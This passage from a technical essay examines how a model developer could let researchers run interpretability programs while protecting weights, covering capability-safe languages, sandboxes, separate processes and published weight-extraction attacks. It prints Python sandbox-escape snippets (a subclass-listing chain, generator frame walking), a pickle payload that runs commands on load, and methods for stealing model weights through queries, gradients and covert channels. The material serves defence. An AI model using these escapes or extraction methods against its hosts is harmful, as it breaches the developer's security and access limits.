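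Supporting fewer operations keeps the trusted base smaller because there are fewer kernels to review. The early version of NNsight supported 217 operations. The developer can also allow only shapes that engineers have tested, and run approved programs in a separate process that holds a copy of the permitted activations but no weights. This keeps the weights out of reach of a faulty addition or `ARGMAX` kernel. Operations such as the logit lens, which needs the model's output matrix, would have to run where the weights are, so their kernels need the closest review.

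## Limiting what code can reach: capability-safe languages

A verifier can compare a program with a list of permitted hook points if the program names every place it will read or write. The verifier cannot make this comparison when the program chooses a layer during the run or calls a library that does. In a capability-safe language, a program starts with no access, and the developer gives it a reference to each thing it may use. A program that never receives a reference to layer 20 cannot read that layer, whatever it calculates.

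Such a reference is a capability. It names a resource and grants the right to use it, and a program can't make one up. The term comes from Dennis and Van Horn (1966), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, an operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and states what the computation may do with it: R for reading, RW for reading and writing. For the three-neuron experiment, the list would need two entries:

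| Number | Object | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Input of the down projection in layer 16 | RW |
| 1 | Final scores | R |

The program refers to each object by its number on the list, so it can't even name an object that isn't there.

### What makes a language capability-safe

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, describes a programming language called E, in which ordinary references between objects serve as capabilities. A program can come to hold a reference to an object in only four ways:

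- It has the reference when the system starts.
- It creates the object itself.
- The code that starts the program supplies the reference.
- Other code that can already reach both the program and the object passes the reference on.

A researcher's program can't create one of the model's hook points, so it can only use those it gets from the developer's code, directly or through something else the developer supplied. By following the references a program starts with, a reviewer can work out the most it could ever reach.

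Most languages offer ways around these rules. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference. Java prevents this but has ambient authority, meaning power that all code has by default. Unless a separate security system blocks it, any Java code can read or delete files by name, which on a model server could include the weights.

Hidden global state is harder to spot. Facebook used to let outside developers put applications in its pages if they wrote them in a restricted form of JavaScript. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010), in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, found that two applications could pass messages through `toString`, a built-in function that both of them shared. One application attached a message to the function:

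```javascript
({}).toString.channel = "message";
```

The other read it from the same place. On a model server, a similar gap could let one researcher's program leave activations where another researcher's program could read them.

Joe-E closes such gaps in Java by forbidding parts of the language. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, describe a verifier that accepts only programs that follow these rules:

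| Aim | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| No forged references | No native methods, which can ignore Java's memory rules |
| No ambient authority | No library functions that reach files or the network without a capability |
| No hidden global state | Global variables can hold only data that never changes |
| No access to an object's private data | No use of the functions that let Java code ignore the word `private` |
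| No capabilities passed on by accident | Error objects can't change after creation, so they can't carry a capability to whoever catches the error |

Joe-E programs can still use much of what makes Java convenient, but someone has to go through Java's libraries and decide which functions are safe, a process Mettler and colleagues call taming. For example, a reference to one file should give access only to that file, but Java's `getParentFile` function returns the file's folder, and repeated calls eventually give access to the whole disk. Another function opens a file inside a given folder, but if the program passes it an empty value instead of a folder, it can open any file on the machine. Joe-E blocks the first function and runs a check before the second.

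Mettler and colleagues consider taming a substantial weakness of their approach, because one mistaken decision about what to allow can undo the language's guarantees. Reviewers of a browser written in E had found several unsafe functions that E's designers had let through. A model developer would have to tame PyTorch in the same way. For example, the object that represents a layer has an attribute containing the layer's weights, so giving code that object as a capability would also give it the weights.

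JavaScript has gone through a similar process. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes Google's system for putting untrusted scripts in web pages. Caja rejected some code and rewrote the rest to add runtime checks. It also froze the objects that all scripts share, so no script could attach a message to `toString`. Its successor, Secure ECMAScript (SES), runs each program in a compartment that has no network access unless the host grants it. Compartments also start without the clock and the random number generator, because programs could use these to communicate secretly. Agoric, a smart-contract company, and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, use SES to confine other people's code.

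### What the formal result guarantees

Maffeis and colleagues turned two of these informal principles into definitions and proved that they keep programs apart. They define a program's authority as an upper limit on the places in memory it might read or write. Suppose program A runs before program B. If A writes nothing that B might read, B's authority must stay the same. If A does write something that B might read, B can gain no more than A already had:

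authority of B afterwards ⊆ authority of B before ∪ authority of A ∪ anything newly created

A language that guarantees both is authority-safe. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language, as they define it, has this property. They also proved that a host can isolate programs in such a language by ensuring, before they start, that no program may write to a place that a later one may read and that no program has authority over a forbidden place.

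The first condition matters when researchers share a model. If one researcher is allowed to write to the residual stream at layer 16 and the next is allowed to read it, each run must have its own copy of the activations to keep their programs isolated. Otherwise the first researcher's intervention could show up in the second's data.

The team then proved that the core of Caja's simpler language, Cajita, is capability-safe. The proof covers the design, not Google's implementation, and assumes that two functions that control access to objects work correctly. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) describes a later flaw outside the core language. Caja renamed web page elements that it didn't allow, and the new name could make a browser treat harmless text as unfiltered markup. Google archived the project in January 2021, noting that it had fallen behind research on web security and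 that people inside and outside the company had reported several vulnerabilities.

### Capabilities for a model

A developer could give researchers four kinds of capability: reading a hook point, writing to it, applying part of the model to a vector, and releasing a result. The illustrative design below uses Python-like notation but is meant for a capability-safe language, where a program can call a function without being able to see the variables inside it.

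```python
def make_reader(run, place):
    def read():
        return copy(run.get(place))
    return read

def make_writer(run, place):
    def write(vector):
        vector = plain_copy(vector)
        check_shape(vector, place)
        run.set(place, vector)
    return write

def make_component(matrix):
    def apply(vector):
        return multiply(matrix, plain_copy(vector))
    return apply

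def make_release(limit):
    remaining = limit
    def release(value):
        nonlocal remaining
        value = plain_copy(value)
        if size_in_bytes(value) > remaining:
            stop("output limit reached")
        remaining -= size_in_bytes(value)
        send_to_researcher(value)
    return release
```

The developer's code calls the four outer functions and gives the researcher's program only the inner ones. Each inner function stores its own private information. For example, `read` stores the run and hook point it belongs to, and the program can't change either.

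In the toy model, a researcher could use the four capabilities to find out how a steering vector changes the next word after "cat". Here `read` and `write` refer to the stream after the layer, and `score` applies the output matrix:

```python
def experiment(read, write, score, release):
    before = top_word(score(read()))    # "sat"
    write(read() + [2, -3])             # (2, 3) becomes (4, 0)
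    after = top_word(score(read()))     # "ran"
    release([before, after])
```

The program can't choose another layer, open a file or print an activation, because it has no capability for any of these. It can still call someone else's library. If the library only needs to analyse a vector, the researcher can pass it the vector but not `release`, so the library can't send anything out by itself.

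The writer copies its input before checking it to prevent a kind of attack that Maffeis and colleagues found in ADsafe, Yahoo's system for confining advertisements. ADsafe let advertisements create most web page elements but not scripts, so it checked that the requested element's name wasn't "script" before creating it. An attacker could supply an object that returned "div" as its name during the check and "script" immediately afterwards. Similarly, an object supplied as a vector could have the right shape during the check and a different one when the model used it. `plain_copy` should therefore accept only numbers, text and arrays, and produce a copy that the researcher's code can't alter.

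Errors need similar care because a detailed error report might include the matrix that the software was multiplying when something failed. `stop` should therefore send one of a few fixed messages, and those messages should count towards the output limit.

A program can recover the matrix hidden inside `score` by calling `score` on chosen inputs, without holding a reference to the matrix. As with the layer's matrix earlier, `score([1, 0])` and `score([0, 1])` return the two columns of the toy model's output matrix, which contains a third of the model's weights. At four bytes per number, the columns take up 16 bytes, so even a 64-byte limit would allow the program to release them.

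The isolation proof doesn't solve this problem. `score` reads the matrix while the program runs, so the matrix is within the program's authority. A developer who put the matrix on the forbidden list could not offer `score`, and if the matrix isn't on the list, the proof doesn't limit what its use reveals. Miller likewise wrote about leaks of access rights and set aside leaks of information.

### Weaker and temporary access

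A developer can make a weaker capability by wrapping a stronger one, which is known as attenuation. This wrapper lets a researcher use the logit lens without seeing any scores:

```python
def top_word_only(score):
    def apply(vector):
        return position_of_largest(score(vector))
    return apply
```

Another wrapper could take a probe's direction r, read h, and return only r · h. Researchers can also write their own wrappers, for example to let a helper program use a capability at most ten times. Mettler and colleagues recommend that designers supply the most useful weak versions of a capability, because people who have to write their own often pass on the full capability instead.

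Access can also be temporary. Some researchers argued that capability systems could not take access back, since a reference works for as long as somebody holds it. Miller answers with a pattern that Redell had described in 1974. The developer hands out a forwarding function and keeps a switch that disables it:

```python
def revocable(target):
    active = True
    def use(*inputs):
        if not active:
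            stop("access has ended")
        return target(*inputs)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal active
        active = False
    return use, revoke
```

If the researcher receives only `use` for a writer, the developer can call `revoke` at the end of the run. A program that keeps running in the background can then no longer change the model's activations, but its earlier changes remain until the developer's software discards the run.

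Switching off one capability doesn't switch off others that it has returned. If `model.layer(16)` returns a reader that refers directly to the layer, the reader still works after the developer revokes `model`. Miller's solution is a membrane, which wraps every capability that crosses the boundary in either direction and connects all the wrappers to the same switch. The membrane leaves ordinary data, such as activation values, unwrapped because turning off a reader can't take back numbers that a program has already released.

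### Why ordinary Python resists this treatment

In real Python, the design above would fail at once. A Python function makes the variables it has captured available to anyone who can call it, so a researcher could get the output matrix with one line:

```python
score.__closure__[0].cell_contents
```

Programmers use this kind of introspection to debug and test their code. Jinja's *Sandbox*, part of a library for filling in web page templates, has to block access to the code inside a function for the same reason. Introspection also leads from harmless objects to powerful ones. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*, written for a game server that runs code from its players, gives the standard example:

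```python
type(obj).__mro__[-1].__subclasses__()
```

This finds the type of any object. It then climbs to `object`, the ancestor of every Python class, and lists its direct subclasses. On a server with many libraries loaded, one of these classes probably leads to functions for opening files or starting other programs. Banning imports of the file library doesn't help, because another part of the server has already imported it.

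Python once had a module for restricted execution, `rexec`, which replaced dangerous functions with safer ones. Python's maintainers disabled it in Python 2.3, released in 2003, because it had known security holes that they could not readily fix, and Python 3 dropped it. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again with pysandbox, a sandbox inside Python, but gave up in 2013. People kept finding ways out, and he had added so many protections that code in the sandbox could no longer do basic things such as deleting an entry from a dictionary. He concluded that this design was a mistake and that Python should run inside a sandbox instead.

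RestrictedPython takes a narrower approach. It rewrites code before running it so that every use of the dot in `obj.name` goes through a function the host controls, and it rejects names that begin with an underscore. The host still has to block other ways around these restrictions. The game server django-moo had to replace Python's `getattr` function, which does the same thing as the dot but bypasses the host's function. It also had to remove a leftover from Python 2 that gave players access to `type`, which they could use to list the server's classes.

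Attackers have found ways out of the sandbox that RestrictedPython didn't block. A generator, a function that produces values one at a time, has an attribute called `gi_frame` that describes its current state. From there, `f_back` leads to the code that called the generator, and following `f_back` repeatedly leads out of the sandbox. Neither name begins with an underscore, so the rule against names that do didn't catch them. The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2023-37271, in 2023. That summer, a hacking contest included a challenge based on RestrictedPython, and ur4ndom's *[UIUCTF 2023] Rattler Read* (2023) records 16 solutions.

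The RestrictedPython documentation warns that compiling code with it is not enough to sandbox that code. A model developer who used it would have to find every way to escape the restrictions through Python and its libraries before an attacker found one, and check again with each new version.

### Data files that run code

A researcher may want to send a trained probe or a steering vector along with a program. Python's usual format for saving objects, pickle, is dangerous for this because loading a pickle can run code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction finds a function by name and another calls it with values from the file. Pickle needs both because some objects can be rebuilt only by calling a function, but it doesn't check that the function has anything to do with rebuilding:

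```python
class Probe:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran while the file was loading",))
```

When the developer's server loads a saved `Probe`, the server prints the message. If the file specifies `os.system` instead of `print`, the server runs whatever command the file contains. Inspecting the object after loading is too late, because the command has already run. NNsight's cloudpickle bundles carry the same risk.

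PyTorch's model files also used pickle. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch by default accepts only a restricted set of objects when it loads a model file. Earlier versions offered this mode as an option, but a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, still let attackers run code. A format such as safetensors is better for a probe because it stores only arrays, their shapes and some descriptive text.

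Sending a graph instead of Python code is safe only if the graph can't include unsafe operations. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, saves models as graphs, and its operations include `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. In *My Model is Malware to You*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found more than a thousand functions in the library that remain active in a saved model. They used 20 of them to build models that leaked files, revealed the machine's network address, or gave an attacker control of the machine. The scanners they tested, including those on Hugging Face, detected none of these attacks.

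Each TensorFlow operation in these models did what its documentation describes, so the models did not rely on a bug. PyTorch has a similar function, `torch.from_file`, which fills a tensor from a file on disk. An experiment that could call it on the model server might load the weights directly. A developer who accepts intervention graphs should therefore start with an empty list of allowed operations and add each one only after reviewing what it can reach.

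### Interpreters built for untrusted code

A separate language can keep much of Python's familiar notation but leave out the dangerous parts. Starlark, which Google created to configure its Bazel build tool, is one example. It has functions, lists and dictionaries, but no classes and no built-in way to open a file, reach the network or read the clock. The host supplies any further functions. Starlark freezes a module's global values after the module has loaded, so programs that share the module can't use them to exchange messages.

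Starlark also forbids recursion and loops without a fixed end, so every program eventually stops. But it may take a very long time or use far too much memory. This program doubles a list 40 times:

```python
def grow():
    x = [0]
    for i in range(40):
        x = x + x
    return x
```

The final list would have about a trillion entries. A developer would still need compute and memory limits like those a verifier for tensor programs sets.

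Monty, a newer interpreter from Pydantic, is written in Rust and runs a subset of Python. Pydantic designed it for code that AI agents write, so it is relevant to experiments that agents submit. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, quotes startup times of a few microseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for heavier sandboxes.

According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, code in Monty can reach the outside only through functions, objects and files that the host has chosen to supply. The host passes in functions by name, much like the capabilities in the earlier design:

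```python
session.feed_run(program, external_lookup={
    'read': read, 'write': write, 'score': score, 'release': release})
```

When the program calls `score`, Monty pauses, the developer's function runs outside the sandbox, and the program receives the result. The program can't look inside the function to find the matrix. But the function runs with the host's full permissions, so a function that accepts unchecked file names could still return the weights.

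Code inside Monty can't call native code, so it can't use PyTorch directly. A practical design would keep large tensors outside Monty, give the program only labels for them, and provide a reviewed host function for each permitted operation.

A small interpreter can also fail for reasons unrelated to its permissions. Monty uses a parser from another project, and Pydantic found that a single line of code adding about 30,000 ones can crash it. Monty therefore reads and runs each program in a separate worker process, so a crash stops only that worker. In a public hacking challenge, Pydantic also limits each session to 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of running time. Version 1.7.0, released in November 2026, is labeled "Production/Stable", but attackers have had far less time to study Monty than ordinary Python.

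### Separate processes as a second barrier

A flaw in the language does less damage if the researcher's program runs in a process that has nothing valuable in its memory. The program runs in a worker process, separate from the model process that holds the weights. When the program calls `read`, the worker sends the model process a request through a pipe, a connection between two processes on the same machine. The model process checks that this run may read the hook point and sends back a copy of the activation. An attacker who takes over the worker completely still can't read the model process's memory through an ordinary pointer.

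The worker could still make system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to do things like open the weights file. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can prevent this by restricting which system calls a process may make. In its strictest mode, a process can only read from and write to connections that are already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. Most interpreters need to request memory, so a practical filter would allow a few more calls. The developer can then place the worker in a network namespace, an isolated view of the network, with no outside connection.

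django-moo's *Why the Verb Sandbox Exists* describes a similar combination around RestrictedPython. Players' code runs in a separate worker process with a time limit, and the server checks permissions again whenever the code tries to save a change. Code that gets past the language restrictions can therefore still fail at the permission check.

A separate process does require copying data. At two gigabytes per second, copying a 20 KB activation takes about ten microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to run a large model. Copying the 10 GB of attention patterns from a 1,000-token prompt would take about five seconds, so it is better to calculate a summary in the model process and send only that.

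Graphics processors make separation harder. A worker that uses one directly must communicate with its driver, which is large and runs partly in the operating system's kernel, and a flaw there could let an attacker bypass the other barriers. It would be safer to keep the worker on the ordinary processor and have the model process run approved operations on the graphics processor. The code for those operations would then be part of the trusted base.

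## How permitted results can reveal weights

The numbers a worker process receives come from the weights, even if the process holds no weights and calls only approved operations. Anyone who knows how the model computes those numbers can set up equations and try to solve for the weights. In the toy model, this took a line or two of arithmetic. In a real model, the difficulty depends mainly on what lies between where a program can write and where it can read.

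### A single linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W:

y = Wx

By a textbook result, the outputs of a linear map for one basis determine its output for every input. A basis is a set of independent vectors whose scaled sums include every possible input. Suppose W has the rows (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1):

| Input | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2·1 − 1·0 + 3·0 = 2 | 0·1 + 4·0 + 1·0 = 0 |
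| (0, 1, 0) | 2·0 − 1·1 + 3·0 = −1 | 0·0 + 4·1 + 1·0 = 4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2·0 − 1·0 + 3·1 = 3 | 0·0 + 4·0 + 1·1 = 1 |

The three outputs, (2, 0), (−1, 4) and (3, 1), are the columns of W, so three runs reveal all six weights.

A researcher who can't choose the inputs can still recover W by reading on both sides of the layer. Suppose the model happens to send (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) through it, and the outputs are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (5, 1). Adding the first and third inputs, subtracting the second and halving the result gives (1, 0, 0). The same arithmetic on the outputs gives (2, 0), the first column. In general, if the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then

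W = Y X⁻¹

This works whenever the inputs are linearly independent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the down projection of one layer takes 14,336 numbers and returns 4,096, so it has 58.7 million weights. Reading its inputs and outputs at 14,336 tokens, or about 15 prompts of 1,000 tokens, would give enough equations to solve for them. But the model rounds its activations, and some input vectors are nearly combinations of others, so an attacker would need more tokens and would recover some weights poorly. An attacker who can also write activations can avoid most of this problem by choosing inputs that are far from being combinations of each other.

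An ordinary ablation can also reveal weights. A program sets one neuron in layer 16 to 0 in one run and to 1 in another, then subtracts the residual streams just after the layer. Apart from rounding, the difference is the neuron's 4,096 outgoing weights. Writing to neurons and reading the stream are both reasonable permissions, but together they let a program recover the down projection.

Returning a single number doesn't prevent this. If the program returns r · (Wx), where r is a vector it supplies, the researcher gets one equation about W, and with suitable r and x the result is a single weight. A 64-byte limit on results allows 32 weights per run at two bytes each, so copying the down projection would take about 1.8 million runs. The limit slows the attacker down, but the program can solve the equations where the model runs and return only the weights the attacker wants most.

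### Why nonlinear steps make recovery harder

Most hook points in a transformer have something nonlinear between them. A small function with two ReLU neurons shows the difference:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂)

For the input (1, 0), f is 8, and for (0, 1) it is 2. If f were linear, these would be its two weights and f(1, 1) would be 10. But f(1, 1) is 7, because the first neuron is off for (0, 1) and partly on for (1, 1). The outputs mix the contributions of both neurons, and a neuron that is off contributes nothing.

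The outputs also lack some information about the weights. Doubling the numbers inside the first pair of brackets and replacing the 3 with 1.5 leaves f unchanged, as does swapping the two neurons. An attacker therefore can't tell which version the developer has, but doesn't need to, since a network with rescaled and reordered neurons works just as well.

Each additional nonlinear layer between the write and the read adds neurons that the attacker has to separate. A program that writes at layer 16 of a 32-layer model and reads only the final scores reveals the weights much less directly than one that reads the stream straight after the write. But this is based on known attacks, and nobody has proved that distance between hook points keeps weights secret.

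### Gradients

For y = Wx, the gradient of a measurement m with respect to the input is

∂m/∂x = Wᵀ ∂m/∂y

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. If m is the first output of the two-by-three matrix, ∂m/∂y is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1, 3), the first row of W. Taking the second output as m gives the second row. Two gradients therefore reveal what took three forward runs. In a language model, the gradient of one word's score with respect to the vector entering the output matrix is that word's row of the matrix.

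Gradients also help to separate neurons. In the function f above, the gradient is (8, −1) at (1, 0), where both neurons are on, and (2, 2) at (0, 1), where only the second is. The difference is (6, −3), which is three times (2, −1), the first neuron's incoming weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this idea into a theorem. They considered networks with d inputs, one layer of h ReLU neurons and a single output, and assumed that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. Their algorithm finds a network that computes exactly the same function, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

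O(h log(h/δ))

queries, each returning an output and a gradient. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. An attacker who sees only outputs can estimate the gradients, but this takes about d times as many queries.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to large language models. A feed-forward network in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 inputs, so the neurons' weight vectors can't all be linearly independent. Its neurons also aren't simple ReLUs.

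Milli and colleagues tested a less exact method, training copies of image classifiers to match both their outputs and their gradients. A copy of a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. For two larger networks that classify colour photographs, using gradients cut the number of queries tenfold. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered inputs, as some explanation tools do, gave practically no protection against copying.

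Gradients give an attacker an advantage over outputs partly because each gradient contains many numbers. An attacker can recover the 784 weights of a one-layer digit classifier from either one gradient of 784 numbers or 784 separate outputs. A developer who counts queries would see a huge difference between the two attacks, even though they return almost the same number of bytes.

### What word scores reveal

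A language model's output matrix turns a vector as wide as the residual stream into a much longer list of word scores. Suppose a model's stream is one number wide, its vocabulary has three words and its output weights are 1, 2 and −1. Every list of scores is then a multiple of (1, 2, −1), such as (3, 6, −3). Someone who sees enough of these lists can work out the stream's width and the weights, except for their overall scale.

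The same reasoning applies to a real model whose stream is 2,048 numbers wide. At most 2,048 of its lists of scores can be independent, so once an attacker has collected that many independent lists, every further list is a combination of them. Counting the independent lists gives the width. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the output matrix W up to an unknown change of basis, obtaining WG for some invertible square matrix G.

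Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The API returned probabilities for only a few words, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen words, and the researchers used this to reconstruct the full lists.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
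|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent lists. They guessed a width of 4,096 because corrupted lists can only raise the count and developers usually choose powers of two.

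Both teams also considered defences. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Hiding the probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Finlayson and colleagues thought removing users' ability to adjust scores would work, but customers need that ability to block unwanted words. The team also pointed out that the leak is useful because it lets outsiders detect when a company has changed its model without saying so.

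The attack stops at the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it. An API customer can't see the vector that the output matrix multiplies, which is why G is unknown. A researcher whose program can read this activation vector has both the input and the output of the multiplication, and can recover W itself. A logit lens that returns every score therefore reveals more than the APIs did, while one that returns only the top few words reveals much less per run.

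### Extracting whole networks

Researchers have recovered every layer of small networks from inputs and outputs alone. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and its output bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out that neuron's weights from how sharply the output bends in each direction. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can account for its effect and move on to the second.

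"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that copied a network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using roughly three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, on any input. But the attacker had to know the architecture, be able to submit any numbers as input, and receive outputs at 64-bit precision. The running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

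Later work removed several of these limits. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced the exponential step and demonstrated their method on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier attacks failed on deeper networks both because the methods were incomplete and because depth makes the computation longer. They fixed several of the errors and ran the first complete extraction in polynomial time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need for the attacker to know the network's layout.

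A developer could respond by returning only the predicted label. This helps, but Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that labels alone can be enough to build an equivalent ReLU network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a neuron that is almost always on can block the attack until the attacker sees it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder to observe in deeper networks. They got around this by recovering the neuron's weights from deeper layers. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers used techniques of this kind to extract networks with four and six hidden layers, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. The layers were only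 16 neurons wide, however, so hiding the scores still greatly limits the size of network an attacker can extract.

Some defences train a network to resist extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on one of them.

### Blocks inside a transformer

Networks with a million weights are tiny compared with language models. But if the restricted language lets a program use hook points to send a vector through one part of a model and read what comes out, an attacker can work on each part separately instead of extracting the whole model from its final outputs.

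Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov expected that an activation function without sharp bends would stop their attack. Transformers commonly use such functions, including GELU and SiLU. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measured how the output curves instead of looking for bends. Each neuron adds curvature only along the direction of its incoming weights, so measurements of different outputs are mixtures of the same directions. Software can then search for a set of directions that fits all the measurements.

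They tested this on small image transformers, where each feed-forward block had 64 inputs and 128 neurons. With 8,193 queries, they closely recovered 87% of the directions in the GELU models and 91% in the SiLU models. They then used 12,000 more queries to fit the remaining weights. When they put the copied block into the original model, the model made the same prediction as before about 93% of the time with GELU and 95% with SiLU.

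Rounding the outputs to four decimal places or adding a little random noise at first seemed to defeat the attack. Both defences failed once the attacker measured curvature over larger steps, which reduced the effect of the rounding and noise. A developer who tests a defence against only one version of an attack could easily overestimate how well the defence works.

One full set of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the number of inputs, or about 34 million for a stream 4,096 numbers wide. The method also doesn't cover the gated blocks in many current language models, where each neuron multiplies the results of two separate calculations on the input.

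Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked gated blocks from Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They compared the outputs for x and −x to separate the two calculations in each block. For six Qwen layers, they recovered the weights for all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. Between 84% and 97% of the recovered weights in each matrix were within one rounding step of the stored value. For a Gemma block, they recovered the weights for every input and output, with a typical error of about 0.5%.

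These results used 64-bit arithmetic, which language model servers don't normally use. When the team ran a Qwen block in the usual 16-bit format, the typical error rose to 4.6% and only 2% of the weights matched exactly. Low precision therefore hindered exact copying but still allowed a fairly good approximation. The team suggested restricting access to isolated blocks, limiting the rate of queries, watching for suspicious patterns of inputs and returning fewer digits, but didn't test these defences.

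The attacks used between 9.9 million and 28.5 million queries, which Shi and Fu estimate would take between 27 hours and 33 days over a network. A submitted program would avoid the network delay. Running a Qwen block 28.5 million times takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which a modern data-centre GPU can do in seconds. A developer who lets programs apply a feed-forward block to any vector should therefore limit computation and output rather than rely on the delay between requests.

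The position of the hook point also matters. Both teams directly chose the vector that enters the block, including its magnitude. In most transformers, a normalisation step between the residual stream and the block rescales each vector to a standard magnitude. Someone who can write only to the residual stream therefore has less control over the block's input and would have to adapt the attack.

Attention heads can be easier to recover than feed-forward networks. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker who chooses the input vectors can exactly recover a model with a single attention head. With one token, the head has nothing else to attend to, so the output depends only on the value weights. With two tokens, the output shows how the head divides its attention between them, which gives equations for the query and key weights.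 For vectors of length d, recovering the model takes about d² queries to it.

With several heads, different weights can produce the same outputs, so an attacker cannot recover the exact weights without further assumptions. The attacker may still be able to build an equivalent model, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a method for transformers with one layer. Recovery is easier if a program can also read the attention pattern, because the logarithm of the ratio between two entries in a pattern is the difference between their scores before softmax, which the query and key weights determine directly.

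These results are the most relevant to a restricted language, but they fall well short of copying a complete model. None of these experiments extracted a language model from its final outputs, and Shi and Fu describe the step from isolated blocks to a whole model as unsolved. That is because the final outputs don't reveal each block's inputs and outputs, which a language with many hook points would supply.

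### Channels outside the declared result

A program can also communicate through things not usually considered results. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing on the confidential data it works with. The program could write the data to a file, or encode them in the customer's bill or in how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could measure. Lampson called the last of these a covert channel because the machine's load was never meant to carry information.

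Error messages can also reveal information. If a verifier leaves some array positions to be checked during the run, it may accept a program that fails only when an activation is above 3. The researcher can then learn from a failure that the activation is above 3. If a run can end only in success or one of three fixed error messages, the outcome carries at most two bits. Reporting which of 1,000 instructions failed could add about ten more.

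Running time can leak information in a similar way. A program could take a slow or fast branch depending on an activation, and if the researcher can distinguish 1,000 different durations, each run leaks about ten bits. At that rate, copying an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight would take about 13 billion runs. These channels are a poor way to steal a whole model, but a few runs could reveal a detail of the architecture or a short password in someone else's prompt. Carlini and colleagues, in their work on OpenAI's models, mention a 2020 attack in which Wei and colleagues used a program on the same server to recover the sizes of all of a network's hidden layers.

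Shared batches expose other users more than they expose the weights. Even when the server gives each researcher only their own rows, other users' inputs in the batch can affect those rows. In some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few parts of the network, each part accepts a limited number of tokens, so one user's tokens can displace another's and change the second user's output.

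Data left in memory is a more direct leak. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that some graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. On one AMD card, a program could read about 181 MB of leftover data for each answer that another user's 7-billion-parameter model produced, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. They did not find the problem on the Nvidia processors they tested.

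Clearing memory between programs prevents one program from returning weights that an earlier one left there, but it takes time. A restricted language can also leave out operations that return memory without filling it first. For example, PyTorch's `torch.empty` creates a tensor containing whatever numbers were already in that memory. Its output has a valid shape and size, so a verifier that checks only those would accept it.

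### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. Distillation trains a second model, called the student, on the outputs of the first. The student can have a different architecture, and its weights are usually very different from the original's.

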